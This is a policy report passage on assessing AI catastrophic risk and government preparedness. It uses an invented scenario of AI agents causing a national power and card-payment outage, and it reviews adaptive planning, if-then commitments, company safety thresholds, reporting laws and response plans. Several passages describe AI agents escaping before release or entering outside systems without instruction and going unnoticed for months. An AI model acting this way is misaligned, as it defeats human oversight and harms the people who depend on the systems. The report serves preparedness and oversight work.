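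Real studies use a computer model and many more futures. In an early one, Robalino and Lempert (2000) examined whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with carbon taxes, subsidies for new technology, or both. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they chose 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible while still matching the economic record since 1950. Combining taxes and subsidies had low regret over the widest range.

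At least one published study has applied the method to AI policy. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), also from RAND, tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures, to find ones that would keep the economy growing without a sharp rise in inequality. All the best packages strongly encouraged companies to improve processes they had already automated. Whether governments should also encourage companies to automate new tasks depended on how hard those tasks were to automate and how fast automation would spread anyway.

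Sytsma defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across the scenarios. This figure depends on which scenarios the analyst includes, so it does not measure the chance that a policy will work. The study also covers growth and inequality, where analysts can adapt established economic models. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using the same methods more widely in AI governance. For the outage, analysts would first need a model of how much damage each measure prevents. SaferAI's cyber models could be a starting point, but they do not cover straying agents.

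### Adaptive pathways

Adaptive planning starts from the idea that governments do not have to choose once and for all. Dutch water managers developed a version called dynamic adaptive policy pathways after new national climate scenarios in 2006 meant they had to revise plans based on the old ones. They began asking how much change each measure could withstand. One dyke might be sufficient until the sea has risen by a metre, and a bigger one until it has risen by two. Planners then need climate scenarios only to estimate when each measure will stop working.

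1. Planners describe the system, define success and list the main uncertainties.
2. They find the conditions under which present policy would stop meeting the aims, known as its tipping point.
3. They list further measures and find the tipping point of each.
4. They arrange the measures into pathways, which show what could follow when one stops working, and compare the costs of switching.
5. They choose first actions, along with any work needed to keep later options open.
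6. They carry out the first actions and watch for signs that the next measure is due.

A pathway for the outage could begin with practicing grid restarts and strengthening the separation between office and control networks. The separation might reach its tipping point when a downloadable model can regularly cross it in tests against active defenders. The companies could then suspend AI agents in their control rooms, but only if they could still operate without them. A grid operator that has lost its manual skills no longer has this option, so paying to maintain those skills is one of the first measures.

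Such an option could greatly reduce the expected loss if governments usually recognise the danger in time. Suppose that companies spend another $1 billion, on top of preparation, to keep enough trained staff and equipment to work without agents at a day's notice. If *p* is 1 per cent, the harm is irreversible, and the governments recognise the danger in time in nine cases out of ten, the expected loss is about $9 billion, compared with $30 billion for immediate suspension. If they recognise it in time in only half the cases, the expected loss rises to about $29 billion, almost as much as for immediate suspension. These figures leave out false alarms, each of which would cause an expensive and unnecessary suspension.

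A warning is more likely to come in time for a rising sea than for AI, because tide gauges track the sea's rise over decades, while a new model can make a defence obsolete before the next budget meeting. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) therefore asks for regulators who can act early and expand their response quickly, and for rules that adjust to changing conditions. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies and scenario planning for extreme outcomes. It also warns that companies and users may get around a rule. A bank that had to suspend its AI agents might move the same work to a foreign supplier, so governments would need to prepare for an attack even while the suspension was in force.

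### A matrix of government capabilities

A loss table needs a figure for every measure in every future. Mengesha and colleagues tried to set priorities without such figures by rating what a government must be able to do in a crisis. They define a response capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. They listed 65 capabilities and planned to rate them against a library of scenarios built from declared axes. In the 2026 pilot they had time to rate only 13, each at most twice.

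Raters first answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could put it together during the crisis without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and its side effects, each out of three. The researchers applied five decision rules to the results, each of which counts the scenarios in which a capability meets the conditions in the table.

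| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The scenario needs it, it is at least partly effective, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios |

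Coordination came first under most of the rules, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top under almost all of them. The exception was decisive-only, the strictest rule about effectiveness. Mobilising institutions met it in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed models met it in 32 per cent, the highest share. Coordination helps a little in most crises, but containment can end one, although it is needed less often.

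Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start work before agreeing on the odds or on how much risk to accept, if a full study confirmed that most rules rank the measures in nearly the same order. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators already work. Both steps are cheap, and the one-day outage exercise would probably show within an hour that they are needed.

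The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because under four of the five, a capability can qualify even if it is only partly effective. A capability that raters consider moderately useful almost everywhere will therefore do well under all four. The fifth rule sets a higher standard for effectiveness and produced a different ranking.

Another problem is that the raters judged each capability as if the other capabilities needed to act on its results would be in place. Coordination, for example, presumably got credit for passing orders to people who could carry them out. In the outage, a minister who finds the right official in ten minutes gains little if the cloud company cannot identify the agents' machines.

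The pilot's reports about gaps need the same caution. The raters judged that a government could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities, and that some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of them at once. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a country with only some of these capabilities may in effect have nothing. That conclusion could be true, but it depends on a small team's opinion that no substitute exists, and that opinion often concerns crises no government has faced. Governments find substitutes under pressure, and a partial response could still shorten an outage by several days.

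The worst-case results rest on the least evidence. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, and the team had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios, the class that includes the outage. Mengesha and colleagues describe all the numbers as illustrative and acknowledge several other limits. Because every scenario has equal weight, the choice of scenarios determines the result. The ratings do not show how to divide a budget, what a particular country already has, or when it should invest. A ministry could reasonably use the method to draw up questions for its own experts, but it should not base purchases on the pilot's ranking.

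### Using forecasts to structure scenarios

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to stop waiting for agreement on the odds. Their 2026 RAND report advises planners to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Planners can prepare for a future in which AI systems do most AI research, for example, even if they doubt forecasts that it will happen soon. Sarma and colleagues recommend concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and difficult, especially those that nobody has prepared for.

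Sarma and colleagues consider a common argument for planning around short timelines, that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s, an unprepared country could face dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a country that prepared early has only paid sooner for expertise and testing equipment it can still use. They also note that badly designed rules can favour large companies, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. Taken far enough, they add, the argument could justify almost any spending on safety.

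They respond by separating measures that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and ways of tracking AI progress are useful on any timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if dangerous systems will arrive soon. For the outage, restart practice is useful on any timeline, since a storm can also black out a country, but suspending the agents makes sense only on some.

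This helps a government decide what to do first, but few people oppose the measures in the first group. It is harder to decide when to adopt an expensive measure from the second. Sarma and colleagues say that governments should base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, and should act when developers or testers demonstrate a dangerous capability rather than wait for its widespread use. Innovation policy can continue whatever the timeline, and help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, provided that governments have built the programmes in advance.

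The report recommends clear triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But it warns against letting these indicators set off a response automatically, because AI systems have already passed several remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. The two positions are compatible if a trigger only requires officials to reconsider a measure. Reconsidering may be too slow for a suspension meant to prevent irreversible harm, because officials would need to decide within hours.

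Such judgements can go out of date quickly. In early 2026 the RAND team described AI models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity. By July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and advise governments to begin immediately and prioritise actions they can complete quickly. The bloc's governments could this month name the officials who can order a shutdown, while payment cards that work without a network might take years to reach everyone.

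## From assessment to plans, triggers and revision

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which led to 22 recommendations. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight by the first months of the real pandemic. The inquiry recommended that governments publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months, and an action plan within six months that lists each step and the body that will take it.

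The outage exercise could end the same way. Suppose no player could find a legal power to make the cloud company shut down its machines. A recommendation to "strengthen powers over cloud providers" would not give any particular person a task. A better recommendation would require the ministry's chief lawyer to tell the minister by 15 January whether the power exists and, if it does not, to deliver a draft clause by 31 March. Anyone could then check whether the lawyer had met the deadlines.

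Planners can set fixed dates for work that is cheap or will be useful whatever happens. Suspending AI agents in grid control rooms would be expensive and may never be necessary, so planners need a trigger for it instead of a date. They have to decide in advance who judges whether the trigger has occurred and what that person must then do.

### If-then commitments

AI developers have adopted triggers of this kind, known as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or development until those protections are ready.

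Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice could give someone a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should not deploy or even keep the model.

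People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects it next year gets protections soon, while someone who expects it never to arrive foresees little burden beyond some testing. Test designers also get a specific question to answer, and security teams know what they must have ready.

It is much harder to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire, the capability that triggers the commitment. Researchers cannot ask novices to build a real weapon and count how many succeed. They can give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, and in 2024 most tests were much simpler, such as questions about chemistry or biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance, but one that passes may still be little help to a novice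 building a weapon. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

Buffers have been difficult to maintain. Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to its safety policy includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. The company had promised a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but had not designed its tests in one field to confirm that the buffer was in place. It had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Because the original promises were precise, outsiders can at least discuss where the company fell short of them.

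In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. A plan needs a default like this for unclear test results, or the people applying it will be tempted to assume that the threshold has not been crossed.

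### Different thresholds and private tests

At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the measures are voluntary, and the update cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently. They did worst on securing model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that frameworks differ in how often companies test, how large a safety buffer they leave, and whether they would delete a dangerous model or only pause work on it.

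*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful weaknesses. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It said in its earlier policy that the right threshold was not yet clear, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version, but it still tests for such abilities.

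A model that could carry out the outage attack might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for example if Google DeepMind judged that few criminals would manage to use it. Outsiders could not easily check either judgement, because companies often rely on private tests. Differences between companies' thresholds also weaken everybody's protection, since criminals can choose the model with the fewest safeguards.

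Anterola and colleagues propose translating each threshold into the extra harm a model would be expected to cause in a year. They then adjust this for how the developer releases the model:

extra harm under release condition *r* = *s*ᵣ × extra harm with public access

Here *s* is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service. It is lower if only vetted customers have access. It can exceed 1 for a downloadable model, because users can remove its safeguards. As an invented example, suppose a model would add $2 billion of harm a year through a public service. If *s* is 0.1 for vetted customers and 3 for a download, the added harm would be $0.2 billion or $6 billion a year. A regulator with a limit of $1 billion a year would allow only the restricted release.

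This makes clear what a company would have to prove, but nobody can yet supply reliable numbers. Anterola and colleagues, who call their cyber figures illustrative, use $500 billion a year as a rough estimate of global losses from cybercrime, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate. The evidence is weakest for the effect of release conditions, and the evidence in biology was too thin for Anterola and colleagues to propose any limit.

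### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was the clearest example of an if-then commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic ended that commitment on 24 February 2026.

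Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive making the same point, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

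Anthropic still makes a narrower promise, which applies if two conditions hold. First, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost or that has contributed to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Second, there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold.

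Mengesha and colleagues write that Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures. This is slightly too strong, since the company also promises to delay when it leads, and an April 2026 amendment made clear that it may pause whenever it thinks fit. But a government cannot base its plans on a pause that a company may choose not to make. If every developer waits for the others, their triggers may never lead to a pause.

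In exchange, Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months, setting out the dangers it considered, its evidence and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also promises a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. It must obtain an outside review of a report's substance only if a model has passed the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge. The trust that oversees the company can also request a review. A minister preparing for the outage can use these reports as a source of warning, but the country's triggers should not depend on a company deciding to stop.

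### What the law requires

Company frameworks have become a model for legislation, and the resulting laws mostly require developers to assess catastrophic risks without prescribing a method.

| Rule | In force | Risk analysis | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The duties it covers since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Scenarios and risk modelling for each systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
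| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework | 72 hours |

The EU code comes closest to requiring the kind of assessment described here. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under Measure 2.2, a company develops scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, and decides on an appropriate number and level of detail. Under Measure 3.3, its risk modelling has to build on those scenarios and use methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define this phrase and that experts disagree on its meaning. Until the European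 Commission's AI Office sets a higher standard, a company could argue that a short story and a rough band for each risk are enough.

SB 53 does not explicitly require scenarios, but it does require developers to send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These summaries are useful for the accidental version of the outage, in which the agents escape before anyone has released them.

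Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component in an electricity grid. Mengesha and colleagues write that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect until those duties apply, even if it is formally in force earlier. The postponement does not cover the reporting duties for the most advanced general-purpose models.

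These deadlines are long compared with the outage. Under SB 53's ordinary deadline, a developer could report its part in the attack a week after the power came back. The 24-hour rule should apply to a blackout in January, but only once the developer knows that its model is involved. The EU code's two-day deadline covers a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and a company could argue that a week-long blackout is reversible. SB 53 also counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer whose agents only broke into another company would not have to report it on that ground.

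### Response plans

A report to the authorities helps only if they can act on it. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the reporting laws assume that a government can identify the source of an incident, contain it and repair the damage, without specifying who would do this. Some of the missing plans are beginning to appear. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents* in September 2025. A month later, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND made the case for planning a response to loss of control and offered a starting outline. Mengesha and colleagues object that each of these works covers one kind of crisis in depth and leaves out the others.

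Planners also have to decide what triggers a response plan. Stix and colleagues found that definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can recover. Several, including the one in the International AI Safety Report, count control as lost only when there is no clear way to regain it. The EU code's definition does not require this. A plan triggered by the stricter condition would start when the fewest options remained, so a better trigger is something an engineer can observe, such as agents running on unauthorised machines.

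Stix and colleagues also propose ways to make an emergency less likely and easier to stop. Before using an AI system, an organisation should examine where it will work, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do, and which actions it has permission to take. A grid operator could let an agent read sensor data and suggest switching operations, but require an engineer to carry them out. Stix and colleagues argue that response plans will be necessary even if researchers learn to give AI systems safe goals, because ordinary malfunctions would still occur. They also think it highly unlikely that society will avoid a loss-of-control threat altogether. That prediction depends on companies and governments continuing to give AI systems wider access, which they could refuse to do.

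Building contacts takes longer than writing a document. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Chatham House found in March 2026 that officials built the networks for responding to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19 only during those crises. The National Audit Office's 2017 investigation found that when WannaCry hit the English health service, the health department had a plan but had not tested it locally, and it was not immediately clear who should lead. Staff who had lost their email shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

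The UK now has a way to look for such gaps across government. Its National Capabilities Assessment tests whether the country could respond to emergencies in general, so a danger can be relevant without a likelihood score. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the UK's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team challenged the results. Mengesha and colleagues call it the only current British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. The science department's AI risk register includes loss of control, but a list of risks does not show whether anyone could respond to them. Mengesha and colleagues also found no body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments. Without such a body, the assessment could find the country well prepared for power cuts without testing whether anyone could stop AI agents that had caused one.

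### A one-page plan for the outage

This plan is invented, including its legal powers and dates. It fits on one page so that a duty officer can use it at six in the morning.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Starts when** | Power or card payments fail in more than one region, and nobody can rule out an attack |
| **Lead body** | The national cyber team directs the effort to stop the attack, and the grid operator directs the restart. The minister settles conflicts between them, or the deputy does if the minister does not answer within ten minutes |
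| **Legal powers** | The central bank can order banks to disconnect from the card network. Nobody can yet order a cloud company to suspend machines. The chief lawyer will deliver a draft power by 31 March 2027, limited to 72 hours and subject to review by a judge |
| **Contacts** | Two people each at the grid operator, the card network, the central bank, the main cloud companies and the main AI developers. The duty officer keeps the list on paper and calls every number on the first Monday of the month |
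| **Signpost 1** | The public AI institute reports that any model has crossed from an office network to grid control equipment, against active defenders, in at least three of ten attempts. Operators inspect every such connection within 14 days, and the minister decides within 30 days whether to suspend control-room agents |
| **Signpost 2** | A developer or a victim reports that AI agents have entered an outside organisation's systems without instruction, and the developer cannot show within 24 hours that it has stopped them. The cyber team warns all operators within two hours of that deadline |
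| **Review** | 1 June 2027, and within a month of either signpost. The plan expires on 1 December 2027 unless the minister signs a new version |

A signpost has to appear early enough for the response to work. Suppose the operators need ten months to rebuild their network connections, and downloadable models trail closed ones by about six months, as Stephen Casper estimated. If the operators waited until a downloadable model could cross the connection, criminals would have ten months to exploit it. Signpost 1 therefore applies to any model, closed or downloadable, which reduces that period to about four months. To eliminate it, the operators would have to start rebuilding before the signpost appears.

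The institute also needs to choose the number of attempts carefully. It would rarely miss a model that succeeds half the time, since such a model would get fewer than three successes in ten only about 5 per cent of the time. But a much weaker model, with a true success rate of 10 per cent, would reach three by luck about 7 per cent of the time. If the institute tested ten such models, the chance of at least one reaching three would be about 52 per cent. Operators can inspect their connections after a single result, but the institute should repeat the test before the minister suspends anything.

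A score on a public benchmark would make a poor signpost. Sarma and colleagues describe a benchmark that was designed to stay difficult for years, but the best models' scores on it rose from 43 per cent to 86 per cent between 2020 and 2023. They also report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of one of its models to a public leaderboard, and that this version differed substantially from the one Meta released. The plan therefore relies on a private test run by an institute that neither sells models nor has to pay for the response.

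Planners can check their signposts against past events. Signpost 2 lets victims report an intrusion because OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for two months. A rule that depended on the developer noticing them would have failed for most of that time.

### What to publish

A full assessment of the outage would help an attacker. For example, it would reveal that the backup data centre depends on one substation. That detail is an information hazard, but the engineers who can fix the problem need to know it. Even a general warning can give attackers ideas. In a 1999 memo that a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

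A published scenario can also cause the harm it describes. In September 2021, leaked remarks that BP would have to limit deliveries to its British filling stations set off days of panic buying, which emptied far more pumps than the original shortage. A headline about a week without card payments could empty cash machines in the same way. Publishing the warning with advice on how to prepare would be safer. Sweden, for example, has sent every household a brochure on what to keep at home for a crisis.

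Scenarios and forecasts can influence the decisions of companies and governments too. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law became a target because companies feared falling behind anyone who met it. Sarma and colleagues warn that optimistic forecasts about AI may likewise attract money and talent, and so speed up its development. A scenario in which a rival country builds powerful AI first could encourage the race it describes, especially if the published version leaves out futures in which both sides slow down.

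Secrecy also has drawbacks. The British government did not publish its report on Exercise Cygnus until October 2020, four years after the exercise, so hospitals and care homes could not use it to prepare. When an assessment is secret, outside experts cannot correct its mistakes, and parliament cannot ask why nobody has acted on its findings. Mengesha and colleagues add that allies can exchange a library of published scenarios without the delays of sharing classified intelligence.

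They defend publishing a list of gaps in government capability by arguing that it describes what governments do, not how to attack, and that an adversary could work out the gaps anyway. This is convincing for a gap such as the lack of a lead agency, but much less so for the substation, which an attacker might need months to find.

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. For the outage, there could be three versions:

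- The public version explains that card payments may take days longer to return than electricity, and advises households to keep some cash.
- Operators, hospitals and local authorities receive the causal steps and the restart order for their region.
- Only the people who have to fix or defend the data centre learn which substation it depends on.

Each version should show where material was removed and give a general reason. Anthropic promises to do this in its risk reports, and it asks any outside reviewer to comment publicly on whether the omissions are reasonable. Some details can also be withheld temporarily. For example, once the data centre has a second power supply, the ministry can publish the substation case as a lesson for other countries.

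### Keeping the plan current

Scenarios can stay in use after they go out of date if nobody has to revise them, as happened with the American planning scenarios, most of which were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues report that this fixed set from the mid-2000s was still shaping the country's capability list long after the threats had changed. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the list with core capabilities based partly on a new national risk assessment. A city that had bought equipment and trained staff for the older scenarios could not change its equipment and training as easily.

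A yearly review would have helped there, but it may be too slow for AI. Sarma and colleagues argue that if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, officials will need to follow several indicators continuously. Different parts of a plan can change at different speeds. The duty officer corrects phone numbers every month, the analysts compare each serious incident with the fault tree when it happens, and the full panel meets once a year or when a signpost appears. The panel should also grade its earlier judgements, as AI 2027 did with its own.

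Frequent revision also carries a risk, because a developer or government that can rewrite a trigger at any time can do so just before it would have to act. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It keeps the old versions and a record of the changes public, and says it will try not to lower its safety goals simply because it has missed them. A ministry could adopt stricter rules that let anyone tighten a trigger but only the minister loosen one, after publishing the reason and the panel's objections. No change would take effect for 30 days, so that nobody could cancel a signpost on the day it appeared.

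### A checklist for judging an assessment

Someone who did not take part in an assessment can still look for signs that it has gone wrong.

| Question | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Whose decision does it serve? | The opening pages name no decision-maker, budget or law |
| How bad is "worst"? | A chart gives deaths or costs without the bound or the time horizon |
| Did the right people take part? | Everyone on the panel works on AI, and nobody has ever run the services that fail |
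| How did the authors choose the scenarios? | Most of them resemble last year's news, and there is no stated rule |
| Does evidence support each step? | The story jumps from a capable model to a national blackout in one sentence |
| Are the disagreements visible? | There is one average, with no range and no dissenting names |
| What happened to dangers without a probability? | They have dropped off the list, or appear at the bottom as if they were unlikely |
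| Has anyone rehearsed the response? | Nobody can say how long it took to find the legal power |
| Do the measures work if the favoured estimate is wrong? | The main recommendation pays off under only one expert's odds |
| Does every action have an owner, with a date or a trigger? | The recommendations begin with "explore" or "strengthen" and name nobody |
| Can an outsider check the triggers? | The company that would have to stop also runs the only test |
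| Has anyone revised it? | The contact list includes people who have left, and the latest major incident is missing |
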